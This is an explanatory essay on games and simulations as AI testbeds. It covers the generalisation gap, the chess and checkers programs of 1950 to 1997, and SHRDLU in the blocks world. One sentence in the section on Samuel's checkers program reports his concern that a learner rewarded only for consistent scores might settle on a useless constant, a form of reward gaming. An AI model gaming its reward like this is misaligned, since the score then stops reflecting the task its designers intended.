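# Games and simulations as toy environments for AI, and what they taught about generalisation

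## What a toy environment is, and what can carry over from it

In artificial intelligence (AI), a toy environment is a small artificial world with fixed rules, such as a board game, a set of simulated blocks or a video game, in which researchers study or test a system. Researchers have written programs for such worlds since the 1950s, and Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024), in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, recall that games served as the field's fruit fly. Researchers usually hoped that something from the toy environment would hold outside it, but that hope is vague about what should carry over and how far. A method may spread widely even if the program it produced is useless outside its game, and a program that copes with a new level of its game may still fail in a different game.

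### Testbeds, benchmarks and open tasks

Most toy environments are games or resemble them. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) defines a game as a formal system of rules with a measurable outcome that an agent's actions can affect. An agent is any system that observes an environment, acts in it and observes the result.

A testbed is an environment whose conditions experimenters can vary to compare systems. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a testbed consisting of a simulated robot in a simulated world. Both have adjustable settings, so an experimenter can keep the robot's strategy fixed and change the world, or the reverse.

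A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The same game can be a testbed in one laboratory and a benchmark in another. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) credits benchmarks with much of AI's progress, because anyone can repeat the test cheaply and every system faces the same one. He also warns that people who optimise for a single measure take shortcuts in everything it leaves out. Benchmark problems are often simplified versions of real ones. Howe and Dahlman (2002) observe this of planning programs, which work out sequences of actions, in *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning*.

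Narrow AI, such as a chess program, handles one task or a well-defined set of tasks. An open task, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, lies outside any simulator, and nobody has fully listed its rules, goals or possible events. To show what chess leaves out, Samothrakis and his co-authors imagine a game in which the rook suddenly starts to move like a bishop. Chess players don't have to prepare for that, but people at work meet comparable surprises fairly often. For some of these, nobody could have calculated a probability beforehand, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty.

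### Why researchers chose games

The rules of Go fit into a few lines, and a computer can apply them unambiguously. A computer can also repeat games quickly. Schaul and colleagues noted in 2011 that one version of Super Mario Bros ran a couple of hundred games a second, and that a computer can run simple board games millions of times a second. Games also come with a score, which separates a bad player from a slightly less bad one, so a learning program gets useful feedback long before it plays well. Physical robots, by contrast, are slow and expensive, and a task like tidying a room has no built-in score.

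Human scores then provide a scale for judging an AI's score. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) used 100 simplified versions of popular phone and computer games. They had 106 people play ten games each, for two minutes per game, and tested seven language models that can read images. With the median human score on each game set at 100, the best of these models, which newer ones have since replaced, averaged 8.5.

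Such a figure depends on the conditions of play. The games in that test paused every second while the models chose their moves. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that the language model GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 52 points on four game benchmarks when the games waited for its answers, but 17.6 when they kept running.

Each feature that makes games convenient also makes them different from open tasks. A company cannot replay last year a million times to find a better pricing policy, and its staff may disagree about what a good year would have been.

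### Agents, policies and rewards

A toy environment can be as simple as a three-by-three board. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, and a coin lies in the top right. At each turn the agent observes its own square and the coin's, then moves up, down, left or right. The agent loses one point per move. Reaching the coin earns ten points and ends the game. The shortest route takes four moves and earns 10 − 4 = 6 points, while an agent that takes ten moves earns nothing.

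These points are the reward, and their total over a game is the return. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action. On a board this small, the policy can be a table with an entry for each situation, but in larger games it is usually a neural network. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the policy as π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

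Reinforcement learning is the search for such a policy by trial and error. In one common version, the agent starts by making random moves. After each game, the training procedure compares the return with the agent's usual return. If the return was higher, it makes the moves from that game slightly more likely, and if it was lower, slightly less likely. After enough games, the agent settles on a four-move route, such as up twice and then right twice.

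If we move the coin to the bottom right corner, the best route takes two moves and earns 8 points. The trained agent may still go up twice and right twice, then push against the edge of the board until the game ends at the 20-move limit with a score of −20. The agent could always observe the coin, but the coin never moved during training, so nothing made the policy depend on its position. The agent has overfitted, meaning it has learned features specific to its training environment that fail elsewhere.

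### Four things that can leave the environment

Someone could run the trained policy on another board, or carry over only the learning method and use it to train a new policy from scratch on a new problem. Researchers can also take away understanding, for instance that an agent may ignore a goal that never moved in training. Lastly, the score can serve as a predictor if agents that do well on the board also do well at other things.

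Descriptions of a "general" game player often leave it unclear whether the trained program or the training method is general. Luo and colleagues distinguish the two in their survey. DreamerV3, one of the learning systems they cover, handles more than 150 tasks with the same training settings but learns a separate policy for each, so only the method carries over between tasks. With the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, the trained program itself carried over. This single network learned 41 Atari games, and its developers then tested it on five others after some further training.

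A program may also carry over in part. The survey describes an experiment with 120 training configurations in which agents learned from recorded play in various game worlds. Skill with the interface, roughly knowing which control does what, helped across many worlds, while knowledge of particular worlds helped only in those worlds and related ones.

Methods differ in how much they rely on knowledge of a particular game. In the textbook *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) orders them from specific to general. The most specific are programs that look ahead through possible moves and judge positions with hand-written knowledge of the game. The same design works for chess, checkers and Othello, but someone has to write new knowledge for each game. The most general methods learn from examples which features matter, and even generate those examples by playing against themselves.

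It is harder to check whether understanding carries over, because no file is transferred. *Ecological Validity* (Cohen, 1995) quotes the AI researcher Steve Hanks as saying that to claim it does, the experimenter must argue that some aspect of the world can be studied in isolation, and that the principles found there still apply without the testbed's simplifying assumptions. This condition is demanding, but even a program that performs badly can meet it. The agent that pushed against the edge of the board is useless as a player, but the reason it failed would interest anyone who trains a robot with its target always in the same place.

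When people judge one another, they treat skill at games as a predictor of ability elsewhere. Chollet points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn, which should show in other tasks. The inference fails for a program, whose skill may come from its programmers' knowledge or from more practice than any human could get. Scores can fail to predict performance even between similar tasks. Howe and Dahlman cite a 1999 study of factory scheduling in which performance on the standard benchmark did not generalise to problems with realistic structure.

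Ying and colleagues go further and call results on even large benchmark collections a poor indicator of open-ended competence. They propose testing on more games, with new ones constantly adapted from games that people choose to play. This may well test a wider range of skills, but only results from outside games can show whether the scores predict anything there. That is a question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

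Claims about toy environments often combine several of these things. Schaul and colleagues answer "well, no" to an old argument that serious progress on chess would produce many insights, as well as techniques useful for real-world problems. That argument combines a claim about understanding with one about method, and either could have been right without the other.

### Four distances

What carries over from an environment can apply to settings much like it or to very different ones. The table gives examples for two programs. The examples in its two middle rows follow a proposal by Samothrakis and colleagues.

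| Distance | A chess program | A program for Super Mario Bros |
|---|---|---|
| New positions in the same game | A position absent from its training games | A known level from an unfamiliar starting point |
| New levels or changed rules | Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces | Levels made by fans |
| Other games | Poker or backgammon | Pac-Man |
| Open tasks | Running a chess club for a year | Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen |

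A program must generalise to some extent to play any game with too many positions to list, because it will meet new ones. In Chollet's terms, a program that plays noughts and crosses from a complete table of positions does not generalise at all, because no position can be new to it. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the term "base generalization" for success in unseen states of a single environment after a fixed amount of training in it.

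New levels usually keep the controls and rules but change the layout. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026), a system receives a game's source code and must produce one player for that game. The experimenters withhold about half of the levels, always including the last, and half of the visual styles. They leave games whose rules the system has never received to future work. Changing the rules goes further than changing the layout because it can alter what earns reward or what an action does. Luo and colleagues note that policies for Atari games have failed after fairly small changes of this kind.

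With other games, it is difficult to tell exactly what carried over. An agent may succeed in an unfamiliar game because it can already steer around objects, without working out any new rules. The game may also be less unfamiliar than it looks. The developers of SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in video games, left certain games out of its training on human play, but they had already tuned its image-processing networks on pictures from some of those games. Goat Simulator 3 was absent from both the human play and the pictures, which makes it the cleaner test. Designers can also build what they know about a test into the system, so a properly held-out environment is one that neither the system nor its designers have seen.

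Success in a new game can also be limited to its opening task. Luo and colleagues describe a small model that learned from expert programs on two or three browser games and then played two new ones. It completed the opening task in 26 of 30 runs in one game and 24 of 30 in the other, well ahead of the alternatives. Every system scored zero on the next task, whose target lay beyond the 100 steps that the test allowed.

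Open tasks differ most from toy environments. Chollet wrote in 2019 that arguably no AI system could yet handle a broad field of activity, such as household work, including situations its makers had not foreseen. Language models have since come much closer. In an account that the survey cites, one engineer at Anthropic reports that the model Claude Fable 5.2 wrote the first version of a playable shooting game, a task with no list of legal moves and no running score. The engineer says the model worked from a single request and took about eight hours, without human feedback.

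### The generalisation gap

For new levels, researchers have a standard measure. The generalisation gap is the average score on the environments used in training minus the average score on held-out ones:

gap = mean training score − mean held-out score

*How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) defines the generalisation gap as the score on training levels minus the score on new levels, using the policy's expected return on each level as the score. For example, if a program completes 90% of its training levels and 60% of new levels, the gap is 30 percentage points. If its makers had tested it only on the training levels, they would have reported 90% and a gap of zero.

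The gap should be considered together with the held-out score, because a program that presses buttons at random might complete 5% of the levels in both sets and so also have a gap of zero. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports games in which the gap is fairly small only because the agents do badly on both training and new levels. The gap is also misleading if the held-out levels happen to be easier. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend it as a supplement to the held-out score. They think it can still help people choose between programs. Someone might prefer a program that scores 62% on training levels and 58% on new ones to a program that scores 90% and 60%, because the first program's results in a new setting may be closer to what people expected from its training.

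That preference makes sense only if the new setting resembles the held-out levels, and an open task may not. In many of these tests, the training and held-out levels come from the same generator, a program that turns a number into a level. One example is CoinRun, a game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Every level puts the player at the far left, a coin at the far right and obstacles in between, and the coin is the only source of reward. The average score on held-out levels estimates how well the agent would do on further levels from that generator. Testing on more levels would make the estimate more precise, but it would still apply only to that generator. Chollet makes the same objection to CoinRun and similar tests, which he says measure only local generalisation, meaning generalisation to new samples from a known distribution.

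No generator produces open tasks. Two programs could both complete 90% of the training levels and 89% of the new ones, even if one consists of a few rules about when to jump and the other is a general-purpose model that could also plan a train journey. Both have a gap of one percentage point between training and new levels, so the gap cannot help anyone decide which program to trust with the journey. A large gap is a warning, since a program that fails on new levels of its own game has probably learned something brittle. A small gap removes that worry but does not show whether the program can handle open tasks. To find that out, researchers need results from open tasks, or evidence that earlier systems' scores on new levels correlated with success outside the game.

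## Checkers and chess, 1950 to 1997

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wrote the first article on how to program a computer to play chess, *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He admitted that the problem was perhaps of no practical importance, but he hoped that solving it would help with similar problems that mattered more, such as building machines that could design electrical circuits, route telephone calls, translate languages or orchestrate a melody.

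Shannon chose chess because its moves and goal are sharply defined, it is neither trivial nor too hard, and its separate squares and pieces fit a digital computer well. He also argued that, since people generally believe good chess requires thinking, a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by "thinking".

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, expected even more. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) quotes his claim that whoever devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". But Simon and his colleague Allen Newell wrote in 1958 that a program also had to make good moves for the right reasons, because they wanted it to simulate human thought.

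The comparison of chess to the fruit fly, drosophila, came from the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod. In 1965 he had to justify using a physics institute's expensive computer time for correspondence chess, and he called chess the drosophila of AI. The physicists were not persuaded, and according to Ensmenger their complaints eventually led to Kronrod losing his post. Simon used the comparison in print in 1973 to argue that psychology, like genetics, needed standard objects of study so that findings could accumulate.

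Geneticists can learn from flies because flies and people share the basic mechanisms of heredity. Whether a chess program shares anything with other intelligent behaviour depends on how it chooses its moves.

### Evaluation, minimax and alpha-beta

A program that could follow every line of play to the end of the game would need no judgement. Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 such lines, so a machine that checked a million of them a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A practical program therefore looks only a few moves ahead and estimates how good the resulting positions are. The formula for the estimate is the evaluation function. Shannon's example is a weighted sum of the differences between the two sides:

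score = sum over all features of weight × (White's count − Black's count)

Shannon gave a pawn a weight of 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5, a queen 9 and the king 200. He added 0.1 for each legal move and subtracted 0.5 for each of three kinds of weakness in the pawns, every time it occurred. If White is a knight ahead and two pawns behind, and has 35 legal moves to Black's 25, the score is 3 − 2 + 1 = +2, which slightly favours White.

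The minimax procedure assumes that White always picks the move with the highest score and Black the one with the lowest, so White cannot simply aim for the end position with the highest score. In Shannon's illustration, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine end positions. Black's best replies hold White to +1 after the first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third, so White plays the first. A deeper search repeats this at every level, working back from the end positions to the current one.

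Much of this work is unnecessary. Suppose the program has calculated that White's first move guarantees +1. It turns to the second move, and the first reply it examines gives −7. Black can now hold White to −7 or less, so the second move is worse than the first, and the program can skip the other two replies. If the first reply to the third move also gives +1 or less, the program evaluates five positions instead of nine and still chooses the same move. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning. Newell, Simon and Clifford Shaw used it in a chess program in 1958, and Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* lists three other people who invented it independently.

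The savings grow quickly with depth. Programmers measure depth in plies, where one ply is one move by one player. With 38 legal moves in each position, a four-ply search has 38⁴ = 2,085,136 end positions. In the best case, alpha-beta needs only 2,887 of them:

- To show that the chosen move guarantees its score, the program must consider one move at each of White's two turns and all 38 at each of Black's. That takes 38 × 38 = 1,444 end positions.
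- To show that no other move does better, it must consider all 38 moves at each of White's turns, but only one good reply at each of Black's. That takes another 1,444.
- One end position belongs to both sets, so the total is 1,444 + 1,444 − 1 = 2,887.

Pruning saves the most work when the program examines the strongest moves first, but it can only guess which moves those are. If it always guessed correctly, it could search eight plies with about twice the work needed to search four plies without pruning.

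### Samuel's checkers program

Shannon thought the chief weakness of his design was that the machine would not learn from its mistakes, so someone would have to rewrite the program to improve it. Arthur Samuel of IBM worked on this problem in his spare time, using checkers because its simpler rules let him concentrate on learning. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) lists what he wanted from a test problem, including definite and known rules. He added that many economically important problems unfortunately lack such rules.

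Samuel's simplest method was rote learning. The program stored positions from its games, along with the scores its look-ahead had given them. If a later three-ply search ended at a stored position, the stored score already reflected three more plies, so the program was in effect looking six plies ahead. After storing some 53,000 positions, it played very good openings, but its middle game had hardly improved. He estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many positions to play the middle game significantly better.

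In Samuel's other method, the program adjusted its evaluation function, which was a weighted sum like Shannon's. Samuel kept the term for piece advantage constant, and the program used 16 more terms from his list of 38. It had to find their weights itself, so it needed a way to detect wrong scores, but it could check a score only against the same evaluation function.

Samuel got around this by using the results of look-ahead to correct the evaluation function. Even a crude evaluation function becomes more reliable when the program applies it several moves later, after captures and exchanges have played out. Suppose the program scores a position at +4, then looks ahead from the position one move later and gets +10. The difference, which Samuel called delta, is +6, which suggests that the first score was too low. Terms that counted in the program's favour should have had more weight, and terms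 that counted against it less. The program kept a running record of how often each term agreed in sign with delta and set the weights from that record. It also moved terms that were rarely useful to a reserve list and tried others in their place.

The program practised by playing against itself. One copy, Alpha, changed its weights after every move, while the other, Beta, kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. When Alpha had lost several times, the program made a drastic change to Alpha's weights, in case small adjustments could no longer improve them.

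In the first series of 28 games, Alpha played extremely badly at first. Fairly good amateurs who played it between games 15 and 21 found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end people described it as better than average, though it still could not win a standard ending with two kings against one. The learning was erratic, and at least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point. Samuel made several changes, such as introducing new terms less often, and a second series went more steadily. Alpha won 18 games, lost four and drew six. It now played a good middle game, where rote learning had been weak, but its openings were poor.

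Samuel concluded that a computer could learn in eight to ten hours of play to beat the person who had programmed it. But the program depended on him for more than the rules, because he had also given its scoring a fixed term for piece advantage. Had he reversed the sign of that term, the program would have become steadily better at giving its pieces away. He also saw that a program rewarded only for consistent scores might count the squares on the board, a number that never changes and is useless for choosing moves. The fixed term prevented this. He tried to get the program to invent its own terms but found no satisfactory way.

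Samuel also wrote that the principles were "of course, applicable to many other situations", but his experiments did not test this. In the sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, he reports that alpha-beta pruning and a better way of learning from published games had greatly improved the program's play, but that it still could not outplay checkers masters.

### Why deep search won

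Chess programmers had to decide whether to examine every legal move or only the promising ones. Shannon favoured selection. He calculated that examining every move for three moves by each side would mean about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move even at one microsecond per position. Human experts examined far fewer. When the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud, one considered 44 positions before choosing a move.

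Selective programs were more popular until the 1970s, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, but they sometimes discarded a good move without examining it. John McCarthy, another founder of AI, reviewed a book on computer chess in *AI as Sport* (1997). He writes that around 1969 programmers stopped discarding moves in advance and relied on computing power to examine them all, and that their programs played better. Ensmenger writes that programmers almost completely abandoned the selective approach after Chess 4.0, a program that examined every move, won computer championships in the early 1970s.

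Deep search had practical advantages too. Ensmenger points out that minimax was easy to write, and that a programmer could change one part without breaking the rest. In 1976 Peter Jennings fitted a microprocessor chess program into 1,024 bytes of memory. Every new generation of computers also made existing programs stronger, while a better method of selecting moves required a new idea.

Chess organisations already had a way to measure the improvement. The Elo rating system, which the US Chess Federation adopted in the 1960s, gives each player a number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. In its common form, player A's expected score against player B is

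E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player rated 200 points above the opponent can expect about 0.76 points per game. Researchers in other parts of AI had nothing like this to show to funders. It was especially valuable in the late 1970s, after the Lighthill report, a critical British review, had led to cuts in AI funding.

The number of positions a minimax program can examine rises linearly with computing power, but its playing strength does not, contrary to Ensmenger's claim that minimax's performance rose linearly. Even with ideal pruning, each extra ply multiplies the work by about six on average. *Computer Chess*, a 1994 article in Dr. Dobb's, estimates that an extra ply was worth as much as 250 rating points for weaker programs but only about 100 above master level. Programs improved steadily because computer speed grew exponentially.

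The article found that machine ratings had risen by about 40 points a year, while the best human ratings had risen by about two. The author extended both lines and calculated that they would cross in 1997. He also thought that new parallel hardware might bring the date forward to 1994, but 1997 proved right. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years.

### Deep Blue

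World champion Garry Kasparov beat IBM's Deep Blue in a match in 1996. In May 1997 he lost a six-game match to an improved version by 3½ to 2½, resigning the last game after 19 moves. The improved version examined about 200 million positions per second and, according to Ensmenger, looked six to eight moves ahead on average.

Deep Blue had 30 general-purpose processors, each with 16 chips designed for chess. Software on the processors searched the first part of each line of play. The chips searched the last few plies, where most of the positions are, generating moves and evaluating the resulting positions in hardware. Chess knowledge went into the evaluation function and a collection of openings that grandmasters had helped prepare, but the search needed none. Ensmenger observes that the evaluation function is the only part of a minimax program that takes much chess skill to write.

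Deep Blue therefore met the usual standard for success by beating the world champion, but it did not meet Simon and Newell's condition. Research had found that human players rarely look more than one or two moves ahead and rely heavily on recognising patterns. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter concluded that a machine can bypass deep thinking in chess, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". Many people responded to a machine that played well by narrowing their idea of what requires thinking, as Shannon had foreseen.

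### The case against computer chess

Ensmenger argues that chess produced little theory about either computing or the mind, and that it narrowed AI research. Geneticists began by mapping the fruit fly's chromosomes and later brought in wild flies to study how populations evolve. Computer chess, he writes, never broadened in this way. Programmers kept refining minimax because it won tournaments, and they neglected methods that might have applied more widely.

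McCarthy had made a similar complaint a month after Kasparov's defeat. He wrote that if geneticists had worked the way chess programmers did, they would have bred racing flies from 1910 onwards, and "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". He named three abilities that programs need for harder problems than chess, including choosing which moves deserve attention and reasoning by analogy. An early Soviet program had used analogy to reject moves that had already failed in a parallel position, but by 1997 programs were rejecting the same moves millions of times.

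The third was dividing a position into parts and analysing each one before considering how they interact. McCarthy imagined a chessboard 32 squares wide. He thought people would play on it almost as well as on a normal board, because they would treat the game as several smaller fights. A program like Deep Blue would face so many possible moves at each turn that it could not search deeply.

McCarthy still thought chess was a good subject for research. He praised work unrelated to tournaments, on how people judge progress in an endgame. He objected to tournament scoring, which rewarded wins regardless of how much computing a program used. He proposed a severe limit on computing, perhaps one second per move on a standard machine, so that programmers would need better ideas to win.

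There is strong evidence that tournaments changed computer chess, since selective programs disappeared from competition. Ensmenger's claim about AI as a whole is harder to establish. During the same decades, other researchers built expert systems, which apply hand-written rules to specialised fields, and nobody knows what the chess programmers would have discovered if they had worked on something else. Selective search also lost partly because the early selective programs missed good moves, a problem that more patient researchers would still have had to solve.

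### What other researchers could use

Minimax and alpha-beta carried over to other games in which two players take turns and both can see the whole board, provided the number of possible moves was fairly small. A position in Go can have up to 361. With that many moves at each turn, a four-ply search has about 17 billion end positions, and perfect pruning would still leave 260,641, about 90 times as many as in chess. The *Computer Chess* article predicted that a victory over the world champion would mean little for robotics or expert systems but might show how to build a Go machine. The prediction about Go was too optimistic, because as late as 2011 the best Go programs played only at the level of advanced amateurs. Computers have since learned to do most of the things on Shannon's list, but translation programs, for instance, do not use minimax.

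Samuel's program never outplayed the best checkers players, but its way of learning from predictions has proved more widely useful than anything in Deep Blue. The method works outside games because it needs only a series of predictions about the same outcome in which the later ones are better informed. For example, a forecaster could use Friday's forecast for Sunday to correct the method behind Monday's forecast for Sunday, without waiting to see whether it rains. Later programs such as TD-Gammon, which played backgammon, and AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, also learned by adjusting early estimates towards better-informed ones.

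The Elo rating scale also lasted. Its formula doesn't refer to chess, so it can rank the players in any contest between two sides. Ratings from the 1970s and 1980s also gave AI a rare forecast that anyone could check, and they pointed to roughly the right year for a machine to overtake the champion. But they could predict only chess results. *Computer Chess* named speech, robotics and common-sense reasoning among AI's next challenges, and noted that none of them had a comparable scale. Researchers would have to decide what to measure before they could create one.

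## The blocks world and SHRDLU

A program needs little common sense to play chess. In *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert (1972) set out a plan for their laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to study children's stories and the blocks world instead of games and puzzles. The blocks world is a table of toy blocks that a robot arm can move.

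Minsky and Papert explained the plan with an example from engineering. An engineer may begin by treating a machine as perfectly rigid and frictionless. The equations then give an absurd answer, such as infinite resistance to disturbance at one frequency. An experienced engineer doesn't discard this answer, because it suggests that the real machine has a resonance near that frequency. The engineer then studies the resonance with a slightly more realistic model. Minsky and Papert called such simplified models micro-worlds. Almost any statement about a micro-world is false of the real world, but it can still lead to a better model.

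They wanted to build several micro-worlds, each a small but complete problem solver, and then learn how to join them. They expected progress to come more from better ways of organising knowledge than from the faster computers and better search methods that were making chess programs stronger. General theorem-proving programs could handle small sets of facts, but slowed down exponentially as the sets grew.

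### A small world to talk about

Terry Winograd, one of Papert's doctoral students, wrote SHRDLU between 1968 and 1970. The program held typed conversations in English about the blocks world. Earlier translation programs had failed because they handled only words and grammar. In *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (1974), Winograd compares the sentences "The fish was bought by the cook" and "The fish was bought by the river". They look alike, but a translator has to know that rivers do not buy fish to interpret "by" correctly in each.

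Because nobody could give a program everything that people know, Winograd (1973), in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, picked "a tiny bit of the world" and gave SHRDLU detailed knowledge of it. A screen showed a simulated arm, a table, a box, and several blocks and pyramids. Objects could not rotate, the arm could hold only one at a time, and nothing happened unless the arm did it. Each object rested on whatever was directly below its centre, so a bridge across two pillars counted as unsupported.

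### One command, step by step

Suppose the arm is holding a red block. The user tells SHRDLU to find a block taller than the one in its hand and put it into the box.

SHRDLU's grammar is itself a program. The first word, "find", is a verb in its basic form, so the grammar treats the sentence as a command and looks for an object. The parts of an English noun phrase come in a fairly fixed order: a word like "a" or "the", then numbers, adjectives, the noun and anything that qualifies it. Here "a" and "block" fill two of these places, and the clause about height qualifies "block". At "and", the grammar looks for another unit like the one it has just found, and finds a second command, to put something into the box.

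As the parser builds each phrase, other routines turn it into a small program. Here the program is roughly "find an X such that X is a block and X is taller than the object in the hand". The database lists the red block as the object in the hand, and a search finds a taller blue one.

In the second part of the command, "it" could mean either the red block or the taller one. SHRDLU's rules of thumb favoured the main parts of a sentence over phrases nested inside it, so the program chose the taller block. It printed this interpretation for the user, then carried out the command.

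To plan the moves, SHRDLU works backwards from the goal. The arm must hold the blue block before it can put it into the box, but the hand is full. For a case like this, Winograd gives a stack of goals, each of which serves the one above it:

1. Grasp the blue block.
2. Get rid of the red block.
3. Put the red block on the table.
4. Put it at a particular empty spot.
5. Move the hand to the matching position.

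With the hand free, SHRDLU checks whether anything stands on the blue block and, if so, plans to move that as well. If a step fails, PLANNER, the language used for planning, goes back to the last choice and tries a different option. The arm moves only when the whole plan is ready.

SHRDLU also keeps a record of its larger goals and the reason for each. If the user asks why it put the red block on the table, it looks up the goal one level above and answers "to get rid of it". If the user asks why it did that, it goes up another level and answers that it was trying to grasp the blue block. In the published dialogue, SHRDLU answers the last in a chain of such questions with "because you asked me to".

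### The complete list

Parsing needs a grammar and a dictionary. The later steps also need a complete list of objects and facts.

| Step | What SHRDLU takes for granted |
|---|---|
| Finding a taller block | The database contains every block |
| Working out "it" | The right object is in the database or the conversation |
| Clearing a block | If the database lists nothing on top of it, nothing is there |
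| Finding an empty spot | The database has the size and position of everything on the table |
| Answering "why" | The record includes every larger goal and its reason |

In the course notes *Shrdlu*, Ben-Avi describes SHRDLU's world as a closed world. The program interprets "every block" as every block in its database, so it cannot answer questions about a block in the next room.

The closed world also helps SHRDLU resolve ambiguous grammar. In the command "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", the pyramid may already be on a block, or the block may already be in the box. SHRDLU first looks for a blue pyramid that is on a block. The database contains none, so it chooses the second reading. In an unfamiliar kitchen, where no database lists every object, failing to find something is much weaker evidence that it isn't there.

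Other programs of the period could also do more because their subjects were narrow. LUNAR, which Winograd describes in his lectures, answered geologists' questions about moon rocks. Its database held many samples but only a few kinds of facts about each one.

### Combinatorial growth

James Lighthill, a British mathematician, reviewed AI for the Science Research Council in 1972, and the council published his report in 1973. He wrote that no part of the field had had the major impact researchers had promised. He thought one general cause was the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of ways to combine the contents of a knowledge base grows far faster than the knowledge base itself. He credited SHRDLU with showing that people use knowledge as well as grammar to understand language, but thought the combinatorial explosion made it impractical to extend the program to larger subjects.

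The blocks themselves show how fast such numbers grow. Suppose that it matters which blocks are in each stack, and in what order, but not where the stacks stand. To count the ways of arranging n different blocks in k stacks, line up the blocks in one of n! orders and cut the line at k − 1 of its n − 1 gaps. The order of the stacks doesn't matter, so divide by k!. The total for all possible numbers of stacks is

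arrangements = sum over k from 1 to n of (n! / k!) × C(n − 1, k − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Three blocks can form one stack in 6 ways, two stacks in 6 ways and three stacks in 1 way, which makes 13. Five blocks have 501 arrangements, and ten have 58,941,091.

A program can rearrange blocks without examining every possible arrangement, which would soon become impractical as blocks were added. Given enough room on the table, it can turn any arrangement of ten blocks into any other in at most 18 moves, though this may not be the shortest plan. It first puts every block on the table, in at most nine moves, and then builds the new stacks in at most nine more. SHRDLU's rules for clearing and grasping blocks also let it avoid most of the search, so the number of arrangements alone cannot explain why the program did not generalise.

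Lighthill's argument is stronger when it concerns facts. Minsky and Papert describe a program looking for "a man in this room". It could check who is in the room, or go through all the men in the world and check whether each one is there. With a handful of blocks, the order of the search hardly matters. A program with millions of facts needs a way to ignore nearly all of them, and the blocks world gave researchers little chance to test whether they had one. Winograd had written advice into SHRDLU about which procedures to try for each goal, and someone would have had to write new advice for every new subject.

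### Unstated background knowledge

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT in the 1960s, thought the obstacle was everything people know without having to say it. *Why Symbolic AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 1998) discusses a story that Eugene Charniak, a student in Minsky and Papert's laboratory, had worked on. Penny and Janet are shopping for Jack's birthday, and Janet decides to buy a kite. Penny tells her not to, because Jack has a kite and will make her take it back. Any four-year-old knows that "it" means the new kite, although the grammar suggests the one Jack already has.

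SHRDLU's rules of thumb about sentence structure would not help here, because the program would need to know that people don't want two of the same present. They do want more marbles, cookies or dollar bills, unless they already have too many marbles, and there are further exceptions. Dreyfus reports that Minsky once thought 100,000 facts would be enough for common sense, but later called AI the hardest problem science had ever taken on.

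Winograd had described the same weakness in 1973. Suppose someone asks for the furniture polish because they dropped a bottle of Coke on the table "and it broke". "It" must mean the bottle, because nobody would polish a broken table. If they had asked for the toolbox, "it" would mean the table. The listener has to work out what the speaker is trying to do, and SHRDLU had only the most primitive means of doing so.

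SHRDLU included a small attempt to connect the blocks world to another domain, ownership. The user could say that they owned all the blocks that were not red, but nothing that supported a pyramid. SHRDLU then deduced that they did not own the box, because there was a pyramid in it. The deduction was correct, but ownership in SHRDLU was little more than a label. The program accepted any claim to own a block, although it corrected users who miscounted the blocks. Nobody could lend, steal or give away a block.

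In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, an essay from the late 1980s, the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus argue that micro-worlds could never be combined to make up everyday life. Business and the theatre, for example, make sense only to people who already share a wider world, so they are not self-contained. The brothers also suspect that common sense consists largely of skills. A child who plays with water for years may learn what to do in thousands of cases without learning a theory of liquids.

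Language models can now follow stories like Charniak's. They learned from large amounts of text, without anyone writing down the rules about presents. This fits the brothers' doubts about hand-written rules and their view that neural networks were worth trying again, but it counts against Dreyfus's earlier claims about what digital computers could never do.

Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, had attacked those claims before the micro-world programme was under way. He complained that Dreyfus took the failure of one algorithm as proof that no algorithm could succeed, and never asked what a computer a million times larger might do. He also pointed out that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while one of his papers was in press. Papert's reply contains no method for giving a program common sense, but his objection about algorithms has held up well. SHRDLU's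 limits are evidence against writing the knowledge by hand, but they don't show that every possible program would fail, which Dreyfus's argument required.

### Entangled parts

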